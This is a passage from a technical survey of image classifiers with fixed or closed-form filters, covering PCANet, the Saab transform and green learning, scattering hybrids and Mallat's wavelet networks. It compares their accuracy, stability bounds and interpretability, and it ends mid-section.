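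PCA chooses the filters without using the class labels. Suppose that patches vary mostly because of lighting, with a variance of 100 in one direction, and that two classes differ only in another direction, where the variance is 1. With only one filter, PCA keeps the lighting direction and discards the one that separates the classes.

Chan and colleagues tested whether labels would help. Their variant LDANet takes its filters from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which maximizes the variation between class averages relative to the variation within each class. On MNIST, its error was 0.62%, compared with 0.66% for PCANet, a difference of four images in 10,000. LDANet did worse than PCANet on six of eight harder or smaller variations of the task, possibly because a small patch contains little information about the class. For example, a short vertical stroke can be part of a 1, a 4, a 7 or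 a 9.

PCANet does poorly on the third test, which is to explain a single decision. The score for the digit 7 is a weighted sum of tens of thousands of counts, such as the number of pixels in the top right block where the third map has sign pattern 13. Each term has an exact definition, but there are far too many terms for the sum to serve as an explanation.

### Why no Lipschitz bound exists

The step H jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and this rules out the kind of guarantee that the scattering transform has. Take two images x and y that are a distance ε apart and lie on either side of a jump, so that one bit at one pixel differs. That pixel leaves one count and joins another. With separate blocks, two counts change by 1 each, so the outputs f(x) and f(y) are √2 apart, and

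‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ = √2 / ε

For ε = 0.001 the ratio is about 1,414, and for ε = 0.000001 it is over a million. The ratio grows without limit as the images get closer, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

The black background of an MNIST digit is an extreme case. Far from the strokes, every filter response is exactly zero, so every bit is 0. Adding noise of a thousandth of a grey level would turn about half of these bits to 1, and even fainter noise would turn just as many.

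The same step makes PCANet completely insensitive to some other changes. Multiplying the image by a positive number multiplies every response by that number and leaves the signs unchanged. An overall change of contrast therefore cannot change the class that PCANet assigns. Adding a constant to every pixel has no effect away from the border, since the filters sum to zero. By the second test, then, PCANet has a provable property, but it covers very few of the ways an image can change.

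Even without a bound, the network can have a low error rate in practice. When Chan and colleagues trained and tested it on digits with random noise in the background, it misclassified only 6.19% of the test images.

### Accuracy beside fixed, random and learned filters

Chan and colleagues also built RandNet, a network with PCANet's architecture but with every filter weight drawn at random from a normal distribution. The table gives test errors for the two-stage versions of both networks, scattering, and the best learned network in their comparison.

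| Task | RandNet | PCANet | Scattering | Best learned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.63% | 0.66% | 0.43% | 0.45% |
| Rotated digits | 8.47% | 7.37% | 7.48% | 4.20% |
| Digits on random noise | 13.47% | 6.19% | 12.30% | 6.08% |
| Digits on image backgrounds | 11.65% | 10.95% | 18.40% | 12.25% |
| Rotated digits on image backgrounds | 43.69% | 35.48% | 50.48% | 35.50% |

The four harder tasks have 10,000 training images each, far fewer than MNIST. On the last of them, PCANet beats the best learned network by ten digits out of 50,000, but it beats scattering by 15 percentage points. Scattering's wavelets did very well on clean digits but much worse once the background varied.

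The differences were larger for faces. Chan and colleagues computed filters from about 100,000 photographs of 129 people, then had the network recognize 120 other people from one frontal picture each. When only the lighting changed, accuracy was 100% for PCANet, 97.64% for RandNet, 46.71% for a small learned network and 20.88% for scattering. The insensitivity to contrast probably accounts for part of this. When lighting, expression and pose all changed, accuracy was 66.49% for PCANet and 42.47% for RandNet. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the learned network might have done better with more tuning. PCANet also achieved the perfect score on lighting with filters computed from only 100 photographs.

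PCANet was less accurate on photographs of objects. On CIFAR-10, it reached 77.14% accuracy, or 78.67% when Chan and colleagues combined filters of two sizes, while the best learned network in their comparison reached 89.59%. Another method in the comparison, which like PCANet finds its features without labels, used clustering and reached 79.6%.

### What the random filters show

RandNet's filters have no meaning, yet RandNet made three fewer errors than PCANet on MNIST. Much of the performance must therefore come from the rest of the design: the two stages, the signs and the counts.

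Random filters can work here because they tend to give similar patches the same integer. If two patches, regarded as vectors, are at an angle θ to each other, a random filter gives them opposite signs with probability θ/π. For patches 18 degrees apart, that probability is 10%, so all eight bits agree 43% of the time. For patches at right angles, all eight agree only 0.4% of the time. The counts therefore describe which kinds of patch a block contains, even though the filters that define those kinds are random.

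Depth mattered more than the choice of filters in some cases. On rotated digits, a single stage of random filters had an error of 14.25%. Replacing them with PCA filters lowered it to 10.55%, but adding a second stage of random filters instead lowered it to 8.47%.

Learning filters from the data reduces error on the harder tasks. For rotated digits on image backgrounds, the error is 50.48% with scattering, 43.69% with random filters in Chan and colleagues' architecture, and 35.48% with PCA filters. Roughly half of PCANet's advantage over scattering thus comes from using PCA filters instead of random ones. On plain digits, however, the stroke patterns visible in PCANet's filters do not explain its success, because filters without such patterns do just as well.

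### The limits of the design

Chan and colleagues say the main obstacle to a deeper PCANet is the size of its output. Each extra stage of eight filters multiplies the number of integer images by eight. With 16 blocks, two stages produce 32,768 counts, three produce 262,144 and four produce about 2.1 million. Adding filters to the last stage increases the output even faster, since each one doubles the number of possible integers. Chan and colleagues suggest using filters that span several maps at once, as filters in ordinary networks do, but leave this for later work.

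"PCANet: A Simple Deep Learning Baseline for Image Classification?" predicted that PCANet would be too simple for ImageNet. PCANet does well when images are roughly aligned and similar in scale, like cropped faces and centred digits, but ImageNet's photographs vary in alignment and scale.

### The Saab transform and its successors

C.-C. Jay Kuo's group at the University of Southern California has developed the idea furthest. The group's paper *FaceHop* (2020) places PCANet between Eigenface, an older face recognition method with one stage of PCA, and the group's own systems, which have several stages. The group calls its approach successive subspace learning. More recently it has also used the name green learning, because the models are small and take little compute to train.

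Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks via Feedforward Design*, introduced the Saab transform, short for "subspace approximation with adjusted bias". A network built from it differs from PCANet mainly in keeping the average of each patch as an extra channel and in passing the filter responses themselves to its last layers, whereas PCANet's classifier receives counts of their signs. The transform also adds a constant large enough to make every response positive, so the rectifier that follows leaves the responses unchanged. Kuo and Madni (2022), in *Green Learning*, explain that the group later dropped the constant because they concluded that the problem it solved arises only when gradient training fits several layers at once.

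Without the sign step, the jumps disappear. The Saab filters are perpendicular to each other and have length one, so they cannot increase the distance between two patches. Each pixel belongs to at most 25 patches of 5 by 5 pixels, so one stage can increase the distance between two images by a factor of at most √25 = 5, and two stages by a factor of at most 25.

Kuo and colleagues computed the final layers in closed form too. They split each digit class into 12 clusters, treated the 120 clusters as temporary labels, and used linear least squares to predict them from the Saab responses. Two more least-squares steps led to the ten digits. The complete network reached 97.2% on MNIST and 62% on CIFAR-10, against 99.9% and 68% for the same small architecture with gradient training. (The 99.9% looks too high, since the group's later papers give about 99% for this architecture.)

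The finite bound gave little protection. Kuo and colleagues attacked the closed-form network with DeepFool, a method that searches for a small change to an image that alters the network's classification. Accuracy fell to 2% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10, almost as low as for the gradient-trained network under the same attack. Comparing the two designs, they rate the closed-form one as easy to interpret but low in robustness.

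Later systems put more stages in front of stronger classifiers. *PixelHop* (2019) showed that the filters settle after 1,000 to 2,500 training images. *PixelHop++* (2020) made the model smaller by filtering each channel separately, which loses little because PCA has already made the channels almost uncorrelated. *E-PixelHop* (Yang, Magoulianitis and Kuo, 2021) added a second round that decides between the two most likely classes. *Enhancing Edge Intelligence with Highly Discriminant LNT Features* (Wang, Mishra and Kuo, 2023) used the labels to create new features, still in closed form. For each of the 511 ways to divide ten classes into two groups, least squares finds the weighted sum of features that best predicts the group, and that sum becomes a new feature.

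Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024) got the highest scores in *Image Classification via Subspace Learning Machine with Soft Partitioning (SLM/SP)*. They replaced the classifier with a soft decision tree, which sends an image down each branch with some probability, and trained the whole tree by gradient descent.

| System | Gradient-trained part | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PCANet, combined (2014) | none | 78.67% |
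| Saab network (2018) | none | 62% |
| PixelHop with SVM (2019) | none | 71.37% |
| E-PixelHop (2021) | none | 76.18% |
| Least-squares features (2023) | none | 76.28% |
| PixelHop++ features with soft tree (2024) | classifier | 87.36% |
| One Saab layer, then a tree with learned filters (2024) | everything after the first layer | 91.80% |
| VGG-16, a learned network from 2014 | everything | 93.15% |

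Systems without gradient training did not overtake PCANet on this dataset in nine years. The jump came when Fu and colleagues used a soft tree as the classifier. They got 75.29% with a conventional tree classifier and almost the same PixelHop++ features, so gradient training of the classifier alone added about 12 points. The last step raised accuracy to 91.80% and made the system a hybrid network, with about a twenty-eighth of VGG-16's weights. The closed-form features did badly with more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they reached 25.24% with the conventional classifier, while the version with learned filters reached 64.66%. Fu and colleagues describe ImageNet as an open problem.

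### What the group means by transparency

Yang and colleagues call every step in PixelHop explainable and the whole solution "mathematically transparent". Kuo and Madni say green learning is transparent because it uses separate modules, each with a statistical purpose and its own local optimization, instead of training everything together. This transparency is about where the weights come from. For any Saab filter, a person can name the covariance matrix that produced it, which no one can do for a filter in VGG-16.

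It reveals much less about individual decisions. The classifier in most of these systems is XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 system has 1,500 trees in its first round and another 2,000 for difficult images, too many for a person to follow. Each tree also compares features with thresholds, so its output jumps as PCANet's does, and the Lipschitz bound is lost again. E-PixelHop offers something closer to an explanation. It classifies every location separately before combining the results, and its maps for pictures of dogs show more confidence around the face than elsewhere. These maps locate the evidence but don't show which features of the face mattered.

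The most accurate versions also weaken the claim, because Fu and colleagues update all the tree's parameters together, which is close to what Kuo and Madni had ruled out to preserve transparency.

The group continues to make the claim in other applications. *A Green Learning Approach to LDCT Image Restoration* (Wang, Wu and Kuo, 2026) lists mathematical transparency among the strengths of its method for cleaning up low-dose CT scans. On its USC page, the laboratory concedes that green learning is less accurate than deep learning for image classification. It proposes narrowing the gap by computing the filters with linear discriminant analysis, the method behind LDANet.

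## Scattering followed by a learned network

Bruna and Mallat's proposal to fix a network's first layers and learn the rest was hard to test on ImageNet because the software of the time was too slow for a million photographs. Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (*Scaling the Scattering Transform*, 2017) rewrote the transform for graphics processors. With J = 2, their program processed a batch of 128 colour images of 256 × 256 pixels in 0.71 seconds, compared with 160 seconds for an older program. They then trained several kinds of network on the output, and Oyallon and colleagues extended the experiments in 2018.

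### AlexNet's accuracy from small patches

The first hybrid network uses the transform with J = 4, which turns a photograph into a 14 by 14 grid. At each position, 1,251 channels describe a patch of about 16 by 16 pixels. Three learned 1×1 convolutions follow, each with 1,024 outputs and a rectifier. Since a 1×1 convolution doesn't use neighbouring positions, each position still describes only its own patch. Three fully connected layers then combine all 196 positions and compute the class scores.

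This network reached 57.0% top-1 and 79.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, against 56.9% and 80.1% for a public copy of AlexNet. A linear classifier on the same scattering coefficients had reached only 17.4% top-1, so the learned layers contribute most of the accuracy. The network also beat two systems that used SIFT, a hand-designed descriptor, on about 20,000 patches per image and reached 54.3% and 55.6% top-1.

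Oyallon and colleagues found the result surprising because AlexNet combines information over a much larger area. A filter in its second layer already covers 32 pixels. They suggest that, to reach AlexNet's accuracy, a network needs context from the rest of the picture only in its very last layers.

Those last layers are enormous, however. The first fully connected layer has 14 × 14 × 1,024 = 200,704 inputs and 1,524 outputs, so it has about 306 million weights, five times as many as all of AlexNet. Although the network describes small patches separately, it has a lot of capacity for combining them.

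A second dataset shows how much each 1×1 layer contributes. Oyallon and colleagues used the intermediate outputs of the ImageNet-trained network to classify Caltech-101, a set of 9,144 images, with a linear SVM and 30 training images per class. Accuracy was 62.8% with raw scattering coefficients, and 76.5%, 80.1% and 82.9% with the outputs of the first, second and third learned layers. The first layer therefore provided about two thirds of the improvement, and it is also the easiest to study.

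### What the first learned layer does

Each of the first layer's 1,024 filters has 1,251 weights: 3 for the blurred copies of the picture, 96 for first-order coefficients and 1,152 for second-order coefficients. Every weight corresponds to a known colour, scale and direction, or pair of scales and directions. In an ordinary network, the inputs to the second or third layer have no such labels.

The labels make it possible to ask how a filter treats rotation. Take the eight first-order coefficients for one colour and one scale, s₁ to s₈, one per direction. A filter computes

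w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈

If the contents of the patch rotate by one step, the eight coefficients shift by one place, and the last becomes the first. A filter that weights them all equally gives the same output after the rotation. A filter with the weights (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) responds to a single direction, so the same rotation can change its output completely.

A Fourier transform over the angles separates these cases. It writes the eight weights as a constant plus waves that rise and fall once, twice or more around the circle of directions:

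ŵ(ω) = Σ w(θ) e^(−iωθ)

Equal weights contain only the constant term, at ω = 0, while a filter that responds to one direction contains every frequency in equal strength. Second-order coefficients have two angles, so the same calculation uses a grid of 64 weights and two frequencies, one for each angle.

Oyallon and colleagues applied this transform to all the trained filters and added up the squared values at each frequency. Most of the energy was at low frequencies, so the weights change slowly from one direction to the next, and the layer averages over small rotations. The layer learned this averaging from labelled photographs without being explicitly constrained to do it.

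Most of the Fourier coefficients were also close to zero. The team set the smallest 80% to zero and tested the network without retraining it. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy each fell by about 2 percentage points.

In his thesis, Oyallon also reports that the energy of the second-order weights lies mostly near the line on which the two frequencies are equal and opposite. Weights with such frequencies depend only on the difference between the two angles, which stays the same when the picture is rotated. For example, a filter of this kind can detect that fine stripes vary at right angles to their own direction, whichever way the whole pattern points.

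This is a real finding about a trained network, and the known filters made it possible, but it describes only the layer as a whole. Keeping 20% of the coefficients still leaves about 250 per filter and 256,000 in all, and nobody has said what any single filter detects. The team also didn't report what happens when 80% of the original weights are set to zero without the Fourier step. The concentration at low frequencies is therefore stronger evidence that angles are the right way to view the layer than the small loss of accuracy is. Oyallon writes that the properties of the next layers are "not yet fully understood".

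### Adding a residual network

The second hybrid keeps more spatial detail and follows the transform with a stronger network. With J = 3, the transform produces 651 channels on a 28 by 28 grid, which a 10-layer residual network (ResNet) then processes. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train. The transform replaces the first layer and the first two of the four groups of blocks in ResNet-18.

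The hybrid reached 68.7% top-1 accuracy with 12.8 million weights. ResNet-18, trained with the same settings, reached 68.9% with 11.7 million. A formula can thus replace ResNet-18's early layers with almost no loss of accuracy, but the replacement didn't make the network smaller.

Stronger learned networks than ResNet-18 already existed, such as ResNet-200, which reached 78.3%. *Compressing the Input for CNNs with the First-Order Scattering Transform* (Oyallon, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) dropped the second-order coefficients to test whether larger hybrids could match such networks. This leaves 75 channels, made up of three blurred copies of the photograph and 72 maps that each show stripes at one scale and direction. The output contains 58,800 numbers, compared with 150,528 in the original photograph and 510,384 in the full transform.

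| Network | Learned weights | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering + ResNet-10 | 12.8 million | 68.7% |
| First-order scattering + ResNet-10 | 11.4 million | 67.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 68.9% |
| First-order scattering + ResNet-50 | 27.8 million | 74.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 76.1% |
| First-order scattering + wide ResNet-50 | 107.2 million | 76.2% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 68.9 million | 77.9% |

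Removing the second order, which accounts for 576 of the 651 channels, lowered the score by only one point. The learned layers can apparently recover most of what it provides. This helps interpretation, since 75 simple channels are much easier to keep track of than 651.

The larger hybrids score 1.6 and 1.7 points below their learned counterparts, and the wide one also needs more weights. Oyallon and colleagues trained the hybrids with standard settings and believe that tuning them would improve the results. The hybrid did better at locating objects in pictures. On Pascal VOC, a collection of about 10,000 images, it scored 73.3 for mean average precision, which measures how reliably a system ranks correct answers above wrong ones. ResNet-50 scored 70.5 and the deeper ResNet-101 scored 72.5. On the larger COCO collection, the hybrid scored 32.2, between ResNet-50's 31.0 and ResNet-101's 34.5.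 The team suggests that Pascal VOC's smaller size may have favoured the hybrid.

### CIFAR-10 and training with few images

The loss of accuracy from fixed filters is clearer on the full CIFAR-10 training set. A hybrid with J = 2 and a wide ResNet reached 93.1% accuracy, while the best purely learned network in the comparison reached 96.0%. Oyallon and colleagues point out that they trained the hybrid with largely unchanged methods that researchers had spent years optimizing for networks that start from pixels.

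The ranking reverses when there are few training images. The team trained both kinds of network on each of five small subsets of CIFAR-10 at each size, and the table gives average accuracies with standard errors. It also includes results for STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 images in each training set.

| Training set | Hybrid network | Learned network |
|---|---|---|
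| CIFAR-10, 100 images | 38.9% ± 1.2 | 34.7% ± 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images | 54.7% ± 0.6 | 46.5% ± 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | 62.0% ± 1.1 | 60.0% ± 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, all 50,000 images | 93.1% | 95.7% |
| STL-10, 1,000 images | 76.0% ± 0.6 | 70.1% ± 0.6 |

The hybrid's lead is more than five times its standard error with 500 images, but only about one standard error with 1,000, where it may be due to chance. The STL-10 comparison is less controlled than the others because the learned network came from a different group and had a different architecture. However, that group used 4,000 additional labelled images to tune its settings, while Oyallon and colleagues used none.

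With 100 training images, each class has only ten. A network that starts from random filters must learn from ten frog images that a slightly stretched frog is still a frog. The scattering transform gives similar outputs for a frog image and a slightly stretched copy before any training, so the learned layers can use the ten examples to learn what distinguishes frogs from other animals. With 5,000 frog images, the training data includes most such variations, and a fully learned network can learn them from the examples. The fixed filters then no longer help, and a network that uses them can't replace them with better ones.

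Tolerance to shifts probably explains only a small part of the advantage. Both networks trained on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images, so the learned network could pick up this tolerance even from a small set. The transform also handles stretching and bending, which the random changes did not include.

### Whether pretraining has removed the advantage

Few people would now train a network from scratch on 100 photographs. Most would adapt one already trained on a very large collection. In 2017, this approach was still weak when the large collection had no labels. STL-10 includes 100,000 unlabelled pictures for this purpose, but the best method that used them reached 75.4% accuracy, slightly less than the hybrid, which did not use them.

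Pretrained networks have improved greatly since then. A linear classifier on the frozen features of a modern one reaches 89.3% on ImageNet, as the first section reported, compared with 17% to 27% for a nearly linear classifier on scattering coefficients. These classifiers were trained on all of ImageNet's labels, so their accuracy doesn't directly measure performance with few labels. But a classifier using features that separate 1,000 classes this well should also need far fewer examples to separate ten. Pretraining has very probably removed the hybrid's advantage for everyday photographs, although neither the 2017 nor the 2018 experiments include a modern pretrained network.

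Pretraining on photographs helps less with other kinds of image. *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022) compares methods for learning from scratch, including scattering hybrids, on five collections. For one collection, photographs of 200 bird species with 30 training images each, the paper notes that pretraining is standard practice. Another contains satellite images with 13 spectral bands, ten of which would have to be discarded to fit a network pretrained on three-colour photographs. In the paper's tests of training from scratch, using all 13 bands raised accuracy by 9.5% over using three. According to the paper, little useful transfer can also be expected from photographs to medieval handwriting, another of the collections. A wavelet transform can process each band or page without modification, so its built-in prior may still be useful there.

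### A learned substitute for the transform

Since the scattering transform can replace learned layers, Oyallon and colleagues also tested whether learned layers could replace it. They trained a hybrid with 20 convolutional layers after the transform, and it reached 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then froze those layers, replaced the transform with a five-layer convolutional network of the same output size, and trained only the new layers. The new network's accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the hybrid's.

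The team concludes that a network can learn the scattering representation. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because the new layers were trained to help predict the correct class, not to reproduce the scattering coefficients. The new layers may have learned quite different features that the frozen layers could use equally well. Based on the published layer sizes, the learned substitute has about 1.15 million weights, whereas a few formulas and settings determine the whole scattering transform.

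Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer either version in this case, although the comparison somewhat favours the transform because the later layers had been trained on its output. Unlike the transform, the substitute does not have channels with known meanings and, as the team notes, is not guaranteed to be stable.

### Later hybrids

Later designs became more accurate mostly by giving the learned part more influence. *A Learnable ScatterNet* (Cotter and Kingsbury, 2019) started from a hybrid of two wavelet layers followed by four learned layers, which reached 89.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding learned mixing between the two wavelet layers (see the next section) raised accuracy to 91.1%. Adding a small learned convolution before the wavelet layers instead raised it to 91.6%, and making both changes raised it to 93.0%.

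The convolution before the wavelets is the bigger problem for interpretability, because the wavelets then measure stripes in a learned map instead of in the image. A channel that used to represent fine vertical stripes in the red grid now represents fine vertical stripes in a learned map, and a person has to find out what that map contains.

Cotter and Kingsbury also replaced single layers of a six-layer learned network with a wavelet layer with learned mixing. Replacing the first layer, where wavelets are easiest to interpret, lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 91.3%, while replacing the third raised it to 92.3%. With only 10,000 training images, replacing the first layer again lowered accuracy, from 84.4% to 82.8%.

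*Efficient Hybrid Network* (Minskiy and Bober, 2022) keeps all the learned layers of EfficientNet, a network designed to be accurate for the amount of computation it uses, and feeds first-order scattering coefficients into it at two points. At each point, a learned block combines the coefficients with the network's own features and sets how much weight each receives. The table gives mean average precision with all the training data and with a quarter of it.

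| Collection | Hybrid, all data | EfficientNet, all data | Hybrid, quarter | EfficientNet, quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 objects | 60.2% | 54.2% | 45.8% | 38.0% |
| Flowers, 102 species | 97.8% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 85.5% |
| Chest scans, 2 classes | 95.1% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 88.9% |
| Chest scans, 3 classes | 87.7% | 85.7% | 79.3% | 78.4% |

Minskiy and Bober describe this as the first scattering hybrid to consistently outperform its learned counterpart. When they withheld the scattering coefficients from the combining blocks, the score fell by 5.1 points on average, compared with only 1.5 points when they withheld the network's own features instead. The extra wavelet computations slow the network by around 60%.

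The baselines were probably far from the best possible. All the networks trained from scratch on at most 24,000 images, and on Caltech-256 a larger EfficientNet scored 49.1%, below the smaller one. This suggests the learned networks had too little data or training, which is when built-in filters help most.

The gain also came with a loss of interpretability. In the earlier hybrids, the learned layers receive information about the picture only through labelled channels. Here the pixels also reach the later layers through learned filters, so the network might produce a correct answer without using the wavelets. The ablation shows that the coefficients matter on average, but not which answers depend on them.

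### How much of the computation is still opaque

The wavelets in a hybrid have no learned weights, so by a count of weights the learned share is always 100%. Counting multiplications is fairer. Cotter and Kingsbury give the cost of their wavelets as 36 multiplications per input value. Their simplest hybrid applies them first to three colour grids of 32 by 32 and then to 21 maps of 16 by 16:

36 × (3 × 32 × 32) + 36 × (21 × 16 × 16) ≈ 0.3 million

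The complete network needs 165 million multiplications per image. The part with a known meaning therefore does about 0.2% of the work.

The hybrid with the 10-layer ResNet contains more than twice as much learned computation as ResNet-18, the network it was meant to simplify. The transform replaces layers that contain about 6% of ResNet-18's weights but perform over half of its 1.8 billion multiplications. However, the learned layers that follow the transform are wider than the corresponding layers in ResNet-18 and, by their published sizes, perform about 4.7 billion multiplications.

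In the network built from 1×1 convolutions, the layer that the Fourier analysis partly explains does about a quarter of the learned multiplications but holds only 0.4% of the weights. The scattering transform has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but this bound doesn't carry over to any of the full networks. None of the experiments explains any individual classification.

A recent astronomy study gives some idea of what the opaque part contributes. In *Beyond classification*, Brown, Exarchakis and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognize galaxies that had recently merged with another, and tested them on 1,379 simulated images.

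| Classifier | Learned weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on standard scattering coefficients | 2,900 | 68.9% |
| Linear, on rotation-invariant scattering coefficients | 638 | 74.6% |
| Scattering + learned convolutional layers | 172,000 | 78.2% |
| Learned convolutional network | 1.15 million | 78.8% |

The hybrid matched the learned network to within the variation between training runs, with about 15% as many weights. Brown and colleagues didn't test adapting a large pretrained model, which they say might also reduce the need for training images but would make the result more opaque.

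The linear classifier with 638 weights is easier to interpret than the hybrid, which has 172,000. It uses wavelets whose averaged responses don't change when the galaxy is rotated, which suits the task because a galaxy's orientation in the image is unrelated to its past. An astronomer could sort the weights by size to see which scales and shapes the classifier uses to identify a merger. The hybrid correctly classifies 3.6 more galaxies per hundred, but its weights can't be interpreted this way.

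## Fixed wavelets in every layer with learned channel mixing

The hybrids in the previous section feed the wavelet outputs into an ordinary learned network, so most of their computation stays opaque. Stéphane Mallat's group has tried to limit learning to operations with a known mathematical purpose. Their first attempt adds one such operation after the scattering transform. Their later networks use fixed wavelets in every layer and learn only the channel-mixing matrices and the final classifier.

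### One sparse code after the scattering transform

A sparse code describes a vector as a sum of a few items from a long list, called a dictionary. Let β be the vector and let the columns of a matrix D be the items. The code α is the list of amounts, none of them negative, that minimizes

½‖Dα − β‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …)

The first term penalizes a poor approximation, the second penalizes large amounts, and λ sets the balance between them.

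If a dictionary contains the items (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector β = (3, 4) can be written exactly as three of the first item plus four of the second, with coefficients totaling 7, or as five of the third, with a total of 5. With λ = 1, the best code is (0, 0, 4), which uses only the third item and falls a little short of β. The best code stays the same if noise changes β to (3.08, 3.94), so coding removes this noise entirely, which helps a classifier if members of a class differ in this way.

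*Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* applied this idea to ImageNet. A learned convolution compresses the scattering coefficients to 256 channels at each position, and a dictionary of 2,048 items then encodes them. Gradient training fits the dictionary together with the classifier. To compute the code, the network starts from α = 0 and repeats one step:

new α = ReLU(α + Dᵀ(β − Dα) − λₙ)

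Here β − Dα is the part of β that the current code doesn't reproduce, and multiplying it by Dᵀ measures how closely each item resembles it. The rectifier then removes every item whose amount doesn't exceed the threshold λₙ, which starts high and falls with each repetition. Each step consists of matrix multiplications and a rectifier, so twelve repetitions form a 12-layer network whose layers all share one learned matrix.

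| Input to the classifier | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering coefficients | 42.0% | 65.3% |
| Sparse code α | 59.2% | 81.0% |
| Approximation Dα | 56.9% | 79.3% |
| Output with a second learned matrix | 62.8% | 83.7% |
| AlexNet, for comparison | 56.5% | 79.1% |

The four scattering networks use the same classifier, which, like AlexNet's, has two hidden layers of 4,096 units. With a linear classifier instead, the sparse code raised top-1 accuracy from 26.1% to 51.6%. The dictionary has only about half a million weights, and at any position about 80 of the code's 2,048 entries (about 4%) are above zero.

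The most accurate variant replaces Dᵀ in the step above with a separate learned matrix. This adds 3.6 points of top-1 accuracy, but the twelve layers no longer minimize the formula, even approximately, so their output is not a sparse code and has no known interpretation. The team used the less accurate version for the rest of its analysis.

The guarantee for that version is also incomplete. The team proved that the repeated step converges quickly if the number of items in use, multiplied by the largest overlap between any two items, is below ½. In the trained network this product is about 60, so the theorem doesn't apply. The step still converges in practice. After twelve repetitions its relative squared error was 2%, compared with 23% and 45% for two older algorithms. The evidence that this network computes a sparse code is therefore empirical.

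### Separating the averages of two classes

Zarka and colleagues next moved the learning in between the wavelet layers. A linear classifier does well when the class averages are far apart and the members of each class are close to their average, so the team looked for one operation to separate the averages and another to reduce the spread within each class.

Suppose we want to tell photographs of smooth cloth from photographs of rough cloth, and a wavelet gives 100 independent responses per photograph. The responses follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 for smooth cloth and 3 for rough cloth. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the responses and compares it with a threshold. Whatever the weights, the sum averages zero for both kinds of cloth and is three times as spread out for rough cloth. With the best threshold, the classifier still mislabels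 38% of the photographs.

If we take absolute values before averaging, the responses average 0.80 for smooth cloth and 2.39 for rough cloth. The mean over a whole photograph is rarely more than 0.2 from the first figure or 0.6 from the second, so a threshold of 1.2 makes practically no errors. The classifier is still linear, and the separation comes entirely from the absolute value.

A rectifier has the same effect if the filters come in pairs of opposite sign. Such a pair loses nothing, because

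ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u

Zarka and colleagues used this to prove that the operation can never make linear classification worse, because any weighted sum of the original responses is also a weighted sum of the rectified ones. The proof doesn't show how much classification improves.

### Concentrating each class around its average

Zarka and colleagues reduce the variation within a class using soft-thresholding, which moves every number towards zero by a fixed amount λ and sets numbers with magnitude below λ to zero.

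Suppose each photograph of cloth now gives 100 channels. Smooth cloth averages 5 in the first channel, rough cloth averages 5 in the second, and all other averages are zero. Every channel also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, so the total variance within each class is 100. Soft-thresholding with λ = 3 sets nearly all the empty channels to zero and cuts the total variance to about 1. It also reduces the two averages from 5 to about 2, which brings the classes closer together, but the variance shrinks much more.

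Zarka and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for classes of Gaussian clusters, if a few large coefficients describe each cluster's centre. They acknowledge that the bounds explain the improvement only qualitatively. In the cloth example, a linear classifier could have given the 98 empty channels zero weight, so lower variance doesn't by itself mean fewer errors.

A test with a single layer of learned filters supports the distinction between the two operations. On MNIST, the error was 1.3% with absolute values and 1.4% with soft-thresholding. The digits are centred, so their class averages are already distinct and there is little left to separate. On CIFAR-10, the error was 28.1% with absolute values and 34.8% with soft-thresholding. Objects in these images can appear anywhere, so the average picture of a class is almost a uniform patch of colour.

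### From 73.0% to 29.7% error on ImageNet

Zarka and colleagues built two deep networks from these parts. Each layer of the first applies fixed wavelets and a rectifier, rescales every channel, and mixes the channels with a learned 1×1 convolution. The second network adds a concentration step to each layer. Another learned matrix increases the number of channels, a threshold removes small values, and the matrix's transpose restores the original number of channels. They tried both soft-thresholding and a thresholded rectifier in this step, and the rectifier can also separate averages.

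| Network | Learned weights (ImageNet) | ImageNet top-1 error | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering transform | 25.9 million | 73.0% | 27.7% |
| Learned mixing between wavelet layers | 27.6 million | 42.3% | 12.8% |
| Mixing and soft-thresholding | 31.2 million | 31.4% | 8.0% |
| Mixing and thresholded rectifier | 31.2 million | 29.7% | 7.6% |
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) or ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 11.7 million | 30.2% | 8.8% |

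The plain transform used four scales on ImageNet and the learned networks used six, so the largest drop in error, from 73.0% to 42.3%, isn't due to learned mixing alone. The concentration step gives a cleaner comparison, removing another 12.6 points of error with only 3.6 million more weights.

The network matches ResNet-18 with an error of 29.7% and no learned spatial filters. But an earlier hybrid by Oyallon and colleagues, which combined a scattering transform with a 10-layer ResNet, already had an error of 31.3% with 12.8 million weights. The main advance is therefore that the spatial filters now have a formula at every depth.

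The network also has 2.7 times as many learned weights as ResNet-18, even though its spatial filters are fixed. This is because the wavelets in each layer turn one channel into 33 (a blurred copy and 8 directions with 4 phases each), and the learned matrix that follows needs a weight for each of them.

### How a shift becomes a phase

Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, asked whether the thresholds were needed at all. They removed them and kept only the modulus. If x(j) is the output of layer j, P(j) a learned matrix that mixes channels and W the fixed wavelets, then

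x(j+1) = |W P(j) x(j)|

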